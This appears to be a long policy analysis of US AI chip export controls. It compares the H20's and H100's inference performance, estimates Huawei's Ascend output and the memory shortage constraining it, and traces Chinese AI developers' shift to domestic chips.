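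*SPAD* (2025) found the same split in simulations of altered H100s. Cutting memory bandwidth by about a quarter slowed prefill by only 8 percent, and removing nearly a fifth of the processing cores slowed decode by about 2 percent. Companies can therefore save money by running the two stages on different machines. *HBM Is Not All You Need* recommends chips with cheaper memory for prefill and chips with HBM for decode, and Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 are divided in a similar way.

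### Two ceilings, worked for the H20 and the H100

Two formulas give the highest speed a chip can reach for one user:

Decode speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Prefill speed ≤ operations per second ÷ operations per token

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up 70 gigabytes. It fits on a single H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory, or a single H100, which has 80. For every token it writes, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes and do one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations.

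*Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the H20's specifications beside those of the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed and memory as the H100. Its figures give the following ceilings.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 3,352 |
| Prefill ceiling (tokens per second) | about 2,100 | about 14,100 |
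| Decode ceiling (tokens per second) | about 57 | about 48 |

The H20 is almost seven times slower than the H100 at prefill (processing the prompt) but 19 percent faster at decode (generating the answer). For a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the H100 needs at least 0.3 seconds for prefill and 10.4 for decode, while the H20 needs 1.9 and 8.8, so they finish almost together. The H20 would finish first if the answer were longer, and the H100 if the prompt were longer.

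This is probably the basis of the best-known claim about the H20. In November 2023, before the chip went into mass production, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) said in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that it was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The figure spread widely in the debate. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* specifies that part of the advantage depends on using small batches, a condition that many people who repeat the figure leave out.

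### Many users at once

Companies usually group requests from different users into batches, so that reading the weights once produces a token for every user in the batch. Output rises with batch size until the arithmetic units are fully used.

With the 70-billion-weight model, the H20 reaches that point at 37 users and the H100 at about 295. The H20 keeps its 19 percent lead up to 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. The H20 can produce at most 2,100 tokens per second in total, while the H100 could in theory produce almost seven times as many.

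In practice the H20 often reaches its arithmetic limit later, because users can share weights but not stored context, which the chip must read separately for each user. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through a case with 64 users in which decode takes about 11 operations per byte read from memory. An H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so when its memory is 80 percent busy in this case, its arithmetic units are only 12 percent busy.

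Zhang and colleagues ran into the arithmetic limit when they served DeepSeek-R1 on H20s at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. They used speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses in one pass. This does more arithmetic in exchange for fewer memory reads. Longer guesses raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one user per chip, but lowered it from 675 to 554 with 32 users per chip, because the arithmetic units then had no spare capacity.

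Bulk serving therefore favours the H100. A server with eight H20s read 16,500 tokens per second or wrote 5,700. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a server with eight H100s read 52,300 or wrote 22,300, about three times as many read and four times as many written. The H100 test's prompts were half as long, which helped it, but hardly enough to explain a fourfold gap in writing. An H100 can also use its idle arithmetic units during decode to read other users' prompts. In *ConfluxServe* (2026), mixing reading and writing in this way raised the use of an H100's arithmetic units from about 16 percent to between 75 and 90 percent, depending on how long users would wait for each token.

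DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only a few of its many blocks of weights, called experts. Using fewer weights per token raises both ceilings by the same factor, so the comparison for one user does not change. In a batch, though, different users' tokens go to different experts and share fewer weights, so decode stays limited by memory bandwidth up to larger batches, which helps the H20. The whole model must still fit in memory, spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. The H20 also suits this because its links within a server run at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's.

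A more recent test shows that memory can make up for much of a chip's slow arithmetic during inference. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) compared a version of the H20 that has 141 gigabytes of memory with Nvidia's much newer B300. The B300 nominally has about 46 times the arithmetic speed, with each chip measured in the number format it used, and 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. For a single user, the B300 generated 384 tokens per second and the H20 271, a ratio of only 1.42. The engineers had tuned their software closely to the H20 and took the B300 figure from a published report, so the gap between equally tuned systems may be wider. The H20 was weaker at reading prompts, and 32 of the chips together needed 44 seconds to read one of a million tokens.

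The H20 is thus good for replying quickly to a modest number of users but mediocre for producing as much text as possible. It is also cheaper than the H100, at about $12,000 according to the Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* (April 2025). If an H100 costs $30,000, it offers four times the output at two and a half times the price, which still makes it the better buy for bulk decode, but by much less than the difference in TPP suggests.

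### What the rules measured

The October 2022 rule covered only chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips, a combination that roughly describes a training chip. BIS dropped the link requirement a year later and said it was revising the control text partly to simplify the calculations.

The 2023 thresholds for TPP and performance density define two tiers. A chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The lower tier covers other chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

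The H20's TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400. Its processor is the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100's, with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below 3.2. The H20 therefore fell outside both tiers, and Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

Faster memory did not raise the H20's TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, the most powerful Nvidia chip on sale in the United States when they wrote, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. But the B300 has only twice the H20's memory bandwidth, which mattered most for decode, so the rules had let China buy a chip half as good as the best on that measure.

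The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) left the same opening. It restricted HBM sold on its own if the memory's bandwidth exceeded 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. It did not restrict HBM packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling H20s to China with memory that a supplier could not have sold there separately.

IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could control every data-centre chip that contains restricted HBM, which would reuse an existing definition. Or it could add memory bandwidth as a third measure, which would be easier to adjust over time. IFP also argued that many H20 sales were already illegal under a different rule, which forbids supplying chips for a Chinese supercomputer. That rule covers any installation that exceeds 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, a level that about 2,700 H20s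 can reach. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered some 1.3 million H20s, so they would have needed about 500 separate sites to stay below the limit.

The US government acted on similar grounds that April. Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The stated concern was that the chips could be used in Chinese supercomputers. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) treats memory bandwidth and TPP as the two measures that determine whether a chip may be exported to China.

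Some people thought the government was wrong to control the H20. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* calls the H20 a chip for deployment, because a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model. On this view, the older thresholds held back Chinese frontier training without holding back the rest of China's economy, as American policy intended, and banning the H20 sent a new and more hostile message. IFP answers that developers now also use inference to build models, for instance by generating training data.

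Leicht has a point about the original purpose of the controls, since the 2022 and 2023 thresholds make sense as limits on training. But if the reason for the controls is to limit how many copies of a model China can run, the H20 is not a harmless exception, because its memory let Chinese companies run models for users about as fast as an H100 could.

Under the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will consider a licence for China case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The definition of memory bandwidth covers ordinary graphics memory as well as HBM, so a designer can't avoid the limit by changing the type of memory. It excludes traffic to memory that the chip reaches over its links to other devices, if the exporter counts that traffic as link bandwidth. Exporters must report link bandwidth, but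 the rule doesn't limit it. A designer could therefore in principle supply a chip with data from outside memory over very fast links, though BIS could still refuse the licence.

The rule takes memory into account, but BIS set the limits high enough to allow the H200. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, that chip has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 4,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. On the 70-billion-weight model, its decode ceiling is about 69 tokens per second, 20 percent above the H20's, and its prefill ceiling is almost seven times the H20's. A Chinese company that could obtain H200s would have no reason other than price to prefer H20s for either stage.

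### Can a chip serve users but not train?

A chip that can run a model can generally also train one, because both jobs consist mostly of multiplying matrices. Slow arithmetic only makes training more expensive. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 takes almost seven H20s, which would cost about $80,000 instead of $30,000 and leave the developer with far more chips to link and keep running.

Tencent may have accepted slower training by using H20s for Hunyuan-Large, a model roughly the size of DeepSeek's V3. The model's published code mentions H20s, though the instructions cover only fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers adjust a model they have already trained. IFP estimates that training the whole model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months.

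Slowing a chip's arithmetic also makes it worse at prefill, so it is a poor way to limit training while preserving inference. A chip that computed only with 4-bit numbers would have less trouble with prefill. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says that at the end of 2025 most training probably did not use 4-bit arithmetic, but some companies already ran models with it. However, developers moved much of their training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers within a few years, so a 4-bit limit might not hinder training for much longer. A manufacturer could also build the weights of one finished model permanently into a chip's circuits. That chip could not train anything, but its owner would need a new one for every new model.

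Limiting the links between chips is a more promising way to separate inference from large training runs, since a group of chips that serves users exchanges very little data with anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry prompts and answers, but not the much larger data exchanges of a big training run.

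At the speeds LMSYS measured on H100s, 128 chips would take in or send out less than 4 megabytes of text per second. Exchanging the changes to 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would require moving 140 gigabytes. At 4 megabytes per second, one exchange would take almost ten hours, and ten thousand would take 11 years.

This would be a much tighter limit than the one the H800 met, and it would restrict some legitimate uses, such as video, which needs far more bandwidth than text. It would also work only if developers kept training in the usual way. If they could compress each exchange a hundredfold and make exchanges a hundredth as often, with the model still learning properly, the 11 years would shrink to about ten hours. Scher and Thiergart see such distributed training as a serious weakness and warn that installations of around 5,000 chips might be used together for one large run.

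Someone also has to check that the owner does not add faster links. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes, but their scheme relies on inspectors having physical access to the data centre. They list inference-only chips among the tools governments would have to start developing before any agreement requires them.

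## How much computing power can Chinese-made chips supply?

The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's current AI chip with faster memory, matches Nvidia's H20 in memory bandwidth and does more than three times as much arithmetic per second. On paper, it is a better inference chip than the H20, so the number Huawei can build matters more now than the design. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips of all types in 2026, with less than 4 percent of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia will ship. Many of Huawei's chips depend on South Korean memory.

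### What makes a chip Chinese?

A Chinese company that designs a chip can have foreign factories make all of it, have the processor made in China and import the memory, or get both at home. Foreign governments can disrupt production of any chip whose processor or memory comes from abroad. If Chinese factories make both, those governments can withhold only the machines and materials the factories use.

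Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was designed in China but relied heavily on foreign parts. A teardown found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei, but Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way. Dies are the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, and each 910C uses two.

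Chinese buyers also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Before the deadline, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues, and with other purchases the stockpile reached 13 million. A 910C needs eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

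Huawei made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, largely from these stocks, so its growth through 2025 is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can supply. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stockpiled memory, or about 10.4 million stacks. It estimates that Huawei's production through 2025 needed about 7.6 million of those stacks, leaving enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 added enough for another 150,000. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up all of this memory in 2026.

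### Counting chips by their memory

Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's output in 2026, so it estimates how many chips Huawei could make with the memory available from each source. The stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is an older type that fits the 910C but not the 950DT, which needs newer Chinese or smuggled HBM. The 950PR, the other version of the 950, probably uses memory closer to the kind in phones and laptops, which the Chinese company CXMT already makes in quantity.

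| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 350,000 | 410,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, both Chinese | 240,000 | 120,000 | 290,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
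| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 | about 1.15 million |

The last two columns convert the chip counts into H100 equivalents, rounded. By arithmetic speed, a 950 counts as half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8. By memory bandwidth, a 950PR counts as about half an H100, a 910C as slightly less than one, and a 950DT as 1.2.

On the same estimate, Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful than Huawei's, averaging almost four H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million. Huawei's share is at most 6 percent across Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

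If CXMT supplies the 950PR's memory, about a million of the 1.5 million chips would have both a Chinese processor and Chinese memory. These would provide only a little over half of the computing power, because the 910C is faster than either version of the 950.

The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated the smuggling figures, including the 150,000 chips' worth of memory in the 910C row, from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

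News from the autumn also casts doubt on the supply of Chinese HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported that in late October CXMT was still preparing limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, and that only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. A month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was selling chips with HBM under its own brand without naming the manufacturer. If none of the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM appeared, Huawei's total output would fall only slightly, to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, but its decode capacity would fall by a large amount.

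### Why Huawei split the Ascend 950

The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. Running the 70-billion-weight model used earlier to compare the H20 and the H100, either chip could process a prompt at up to 7,100 tokens per second, half the H100's maximum. For a single user, the 950PR could generate at most 23 tokens per second and the 950DT at most 57.

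A company that owns both can therefore use the 950PRs for reading and reserve the 950DTs, with the scarce HBM inside them, for writing. Huawei's schedule also fits this explanation. It was mass-producing the 950PR early in 2026, when CXMT made almost no HBM, and scheduled the 950DT for the end of the year.

In September 2025 Huawei promised that the 950PR would carry Huawei's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Epoch AI doubts that this is ordinary HBM because a purported image of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor.

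Huawei also made the processor smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, about 18 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with about 35 percent of the smaller ones, so each wafer would yield about twice as much usable processor area. In December 2025, McGuire noted that Huawei's next chip would be less powerful than its current one and suggested that Chinese factories might be struggling. That is probably right, and the smaller die is a sensible response.

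In September 2026 Huawei extended the split to its next generation of chips and moved the launch forward. The training and decode version, the 960DT, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is more bandwidth than Nvidia's B300 has. But each 960DT needs as much memory as three of the 96-gigabyte 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026, and launching the chip earlier does not make that memory available sooner.

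### Counting bandwidth instead of arithmetic

According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 2026 chips together have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, and Nvidia's have about as much as 21 million. That gives Huawei a share of between 5 and 6 percent by bandwidth. Its share of arithmetic throughput is under 4 percent.

The difference is larger for chips that use Chinese HBM. They equal about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output by arithmetic and 1.4 percent by bandwidth. Epoch AI expects those shares to rise to about 1 percent and 3.2 percent in 2028. Because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, being three or four years behind leaves Huawei with a smaller gap in bandwidth than in arithmetic.

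Neither share describes a whole data centre, which needs both bandwidth and arithmetic. Both shares also assume that the chips reach their rated speed. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, although its rated arithmetic speed is about 80 percent of the H100's. The 950 may do better or worse relative to its rating.

Epoch AI guessed that a 950DT would cost $20,000, which would have given it the same bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price the 950DT offers about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar. But Chinese buyers cannot get a B300 for $40,000. On the black market in November, a B300 cost roughly $350,000 if a rack holds eight, so the 950DT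 gives them almost five times as much bandwidth per dollar.

### Do the chips run out of memory or processors first?

Patel and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, argued in September 2025 that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited how many AI processors Huawei could make. They put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that at most a third of it would be enough to make millions of Ascend processors. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. But they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

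Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. This is compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million because half of those chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory. They had considered such memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei used it for the one stage of inference where slower memory hurts performance least.

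Prices since then support the claim about memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relates that a Shenzhen broker told The Information that the price of a unit of HBM3E in China had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, the four units needed for one 950DT would cost about $16,000. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own HBM and told them that the 960DT will largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A company short of processors rather than memory would have no reason to ask for this. This account relies on anonymous dealers and customers, but it is consistent with the price rises that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers made in September because of memory costs.

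However, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) puts the immediate limit at SMIC's factories. SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), and an analyst later put the figure at 98 percent. These figures include SMIC's many older production lines, so they do not show that the lines for AI chips are full. The waits of more than a year for the latest chips do not show which part is short either, since a shortage of either one would cause them.

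Processors may become scarcer in 2027. Patel and colleagues assumed that Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi would keep making their chips at TSMC, leaving SMIC free to make AI chips. The American rule of 19 November 2026 undermines that assumption. It ended an exemption that let Chinese designers have chips of 16 nanometres and below made abroad without a licence if the factory or packager certified that each had fewer than 30 billion transistors (经济观察报 [Economic Observer], 2026, *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*). TSMC has reportedly paused the affected orders, which cover phones, cars and optical communications as well as AI. Some of that work will now need the same Chinese production lines as AI chips, and SMIC cannot expand quickly. Its co-chief executive said in November that some equipment takes more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain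 tight through 2027*).

### An estimate that starts from chip counts

McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, projected Huawei's output from reported numbers of finished chips. In his middle case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, with about 2 percent of Nvidia's computing power. In his high case, it makes 2 million, with about 4 percent. In both cases, the share roughly halves by 2027, to between 1 and 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips improve faster.

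McGuire's 2026 range includes Epoch AI's figure, but his range is more prone to error because it relies on production reports that disagree widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips, while press sources expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei actually made about that many.

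His later high case, by contrast, is probably too high because it doesn't account for memory supply. Four million Ascend 950s in 2027 would need 16 million HBM stacks if all of them were 950DTs, which is more than the entire 2024 stockpile. Huawei could reach four million only by making mostly 950PRs or by getting far more HBM than anyone expects Chinese factories to produce.

### Forecasts to 2030

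To see what Huawei could sustain, Epoch AI modelled production from Chinese HBM alone, without the stockpile, smuggling or the 950PR.

| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | about 0.5 percent |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1 percent |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM added | about 11 million | about 11 percent |
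| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The model uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as rival chip designers take more. Epoch AI reads the wafer forecasts as year-end rates and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. These two timing assumptions alone cut the 2026 figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

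The 2030 scenario assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, an 18-fold increase over four years. Epoch AI has no projection of Nvidia's output for 2030, so it compares the result with its projection for 2028. The real share would be smaller if Nvidia's output kept growing after 2028.

In this forecast, memory supply accounts for less of Nvidia's lead over Huawei as time passes. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of nearly 200 times in computing power. By 2028 it has only 11 times as much memory but 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per unit area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei plans to compensate by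 stacking processor layers, but its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to use a similar technique.

The forecast could be too low for several reasons. It leaves out chips without HBM, and if Huawei kept making 750,000 chips like the 950PR every year, they would add about 380,000 H100-equivalents to each year's total. Huawei now plans a 960PR that is twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as expected, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026). That makes it more likely that Huawei will keep making prefill chips, though they might use HBM. Better methods of running models could also reduce the need for bandwidth, but they would help Nvidia's customers too.

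The estimate could also be too high, mainly because of CXMT's poor yields. According to Popa, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation in tests. Smuggling on the scale of the 2028 scenario looks infeasible. Epoch AI called it implausible at an estimated cost of more than $40 billion, and the same memory would cost several hundred billion dollars at November's price in Shenzhen.

### Other Chinese designers

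Cambricon, Huawei's best-known Chinese rival, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, McGuire reports. If all of them matched its Siyuan 590, which has 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's old A100, they would add about 75,000 H100-equivalents. Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also expanding production of their own chips.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the AI computing power Chinese designers produce, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The designers use the same CXMT memory and mostly the same SMIC production lines, so Huawei may make fewer chips if Cambricon makes more. Adding up each company's sales targets would therefore overstate what China can make.

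### A small share can be a large amount

Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's shows how far behind China is, but not how much AI China can run. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM grows about eightfold between 2026 and 2028, but rises only from about 0.5 to 1 percent of Nvidia's because Nvidia is growing fast too.

Huawei may produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. That is about three times the computing power of the largest data centre operating in December 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire puts at about 275,000 H200s. (An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100.) It is also nearly as much as Chinese companies were expected to be renting abroad by the end of the year. Part of this supply is already in use. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei told its September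 2026 conference that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes". If each has the standard 384 chips, that is at least 384,000 chips, or roughly 310,000 H100-equivalents.

The 320,000 950DTs in the 2026 estimate could run more than 2 million instances of DeepSeek-R1 at once. When Ant Group's engineers served that model in bulk, each H20 wrote about 700 tokens per second, and the 950DT has the same memory bandwidth. If Huawei's weaker software halves the speed and 950PRs read the prompts, the 950DTs would together write about 110 million tokens per second, or about 50 per second for each instance. A larger model would reduce the number of instances, and the estimate of 320,000 chips may itself be too high, but even a quarter of the result would be half a million instances.

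Uncertainty about Huawei's chip output matters more for estimating how many model instances Chinese chips can run than for judging who leads in computing power. If Huawei made twice as many chips as expected, the number of instances would double, but Nvidia would still ship more than ten times as much computing power.

Huawei's output is large, but the company admits that it cannot keep up with orders, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing held back a shipment of about 600,000 H200s, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*. Those chips would have supplied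 two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 production.

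## How far have Chinese AI companies moved to domestic chips, and did the controls cause it?

Chinese AI companies have moved further toward domestic chips for inference than for training, but the gap is closing. By August 2025, DeepSeek had reportedly failed to train its next model on Huawei hardware. By the end of 2026, Meituan, ByteDance and China Telecom had all reported pre-training language models on Chinese-designed chips. The Chinese government had wanted this switch for years before the US restricted AI chip exports, and the restrictions gave Chinese companies their own reason to switch.

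### Serving users

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 after working with Huawei to ensure it ran on Ascend chips. DeepSeek also built it to run on Cambricon's chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to it on the day of its release. *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026) calls V4 the first frontier Chinese model that its developer tuned for domestic inference hardware from the outset.

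Running a model on the day it launches is much easier than serving it to millions of people. When it launched V4, DeepSeek warned that the model's throughput would suffer until Huawei shipped its 950PR supernodes in volume in the second half of the year, as Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

On 1 December, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models in production, along with some operating data. According to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, DeepInfer already handles large-scale user traffic for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950 chips. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, and the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each card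 earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour. A busy 950DT would earn back Huawei's September price in about three months, not counting servers, networks and electricity.

These are DeepSeek's own figures for one of its smaller models. DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell generation (SM100), so DeepSeek may still serve some users from Nvidia chips, perhaps abroad. But the figures do show that the 950DT is in commercial use, which was in doubt while Chinese memory makers were struggling to produce HBM. They don't show who made the chips' memory.

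Moving to domestic chips has not ended the shortage. MiniMax worked with Huawei to run its models on Ascend, but its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model only 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, Global Times).

### Training, model by model

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples, and often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Generating those attempts is inference, so reinforcement learning should be easier than pre-training to move to inference chips.

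DeepSeek's first attempt at training on Huawei chips went badly. Chinese regulators encouraged the company to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 in January 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which summarises a Financial Times report. DeepSeek tried to train R2, R1's planned successor, on the chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei for inference, according to TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025). Analysts thought Ascend suffered from unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

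In May, Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) had already described training a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend 910Bs and reported that it performed about as well as R1. Utilisation reached 30 percent, up from 18.9 percent before tuning, meaning that 30 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic went into calculations the model strictly needs. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, so 15 trillion tokens would take it about four months. DeepSeek trained V3, a model of similar size, in less than two months on a third as many H800s. Much of that difference is because the 910B is a weaker chip. But Huawei's engineers made training work on Ascend in the same year that DeepSeek's engineers could not, even with Huawei's help, which suggests that the knowledge was hard to pass on.

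The hardware behind V4 is less clear. Kumar and Sahu cite multiple sources suggesting that DeepSeek trained it on a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei 910Cs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical paper, suggests that Nvidia played a large role. DeepSeek's engineers wanted the low-level programs they wrote for the model to match hand-written Nvidia versions bit for bit. They tested one important program on both Nvidia and Huawei's Ascend chips, but published only the Nvidia version. The program sped up inference by 50 to 73 percent, and by up to 96 percent in latency-sensitive work such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning. This doesn't establish that any of V4's reinforcement learning ran on Ascend.

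In July 2026, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* described further training of DeepSeek's finished V4 models on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The team continued pre-training the models on specialist material and fine-tuned them, both for operations research (the mathematics of scheduling and logistics), but did not use reinforcement learning. It worked with Huawei and used at least 1,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. *SLAI T-Rex* also noted that most published work on the later training of very large models, including DeepSeek's, Moonshot's on Kimi and Z.ai's on GLM-5, relied on systems built for Nvidia or Google chips.

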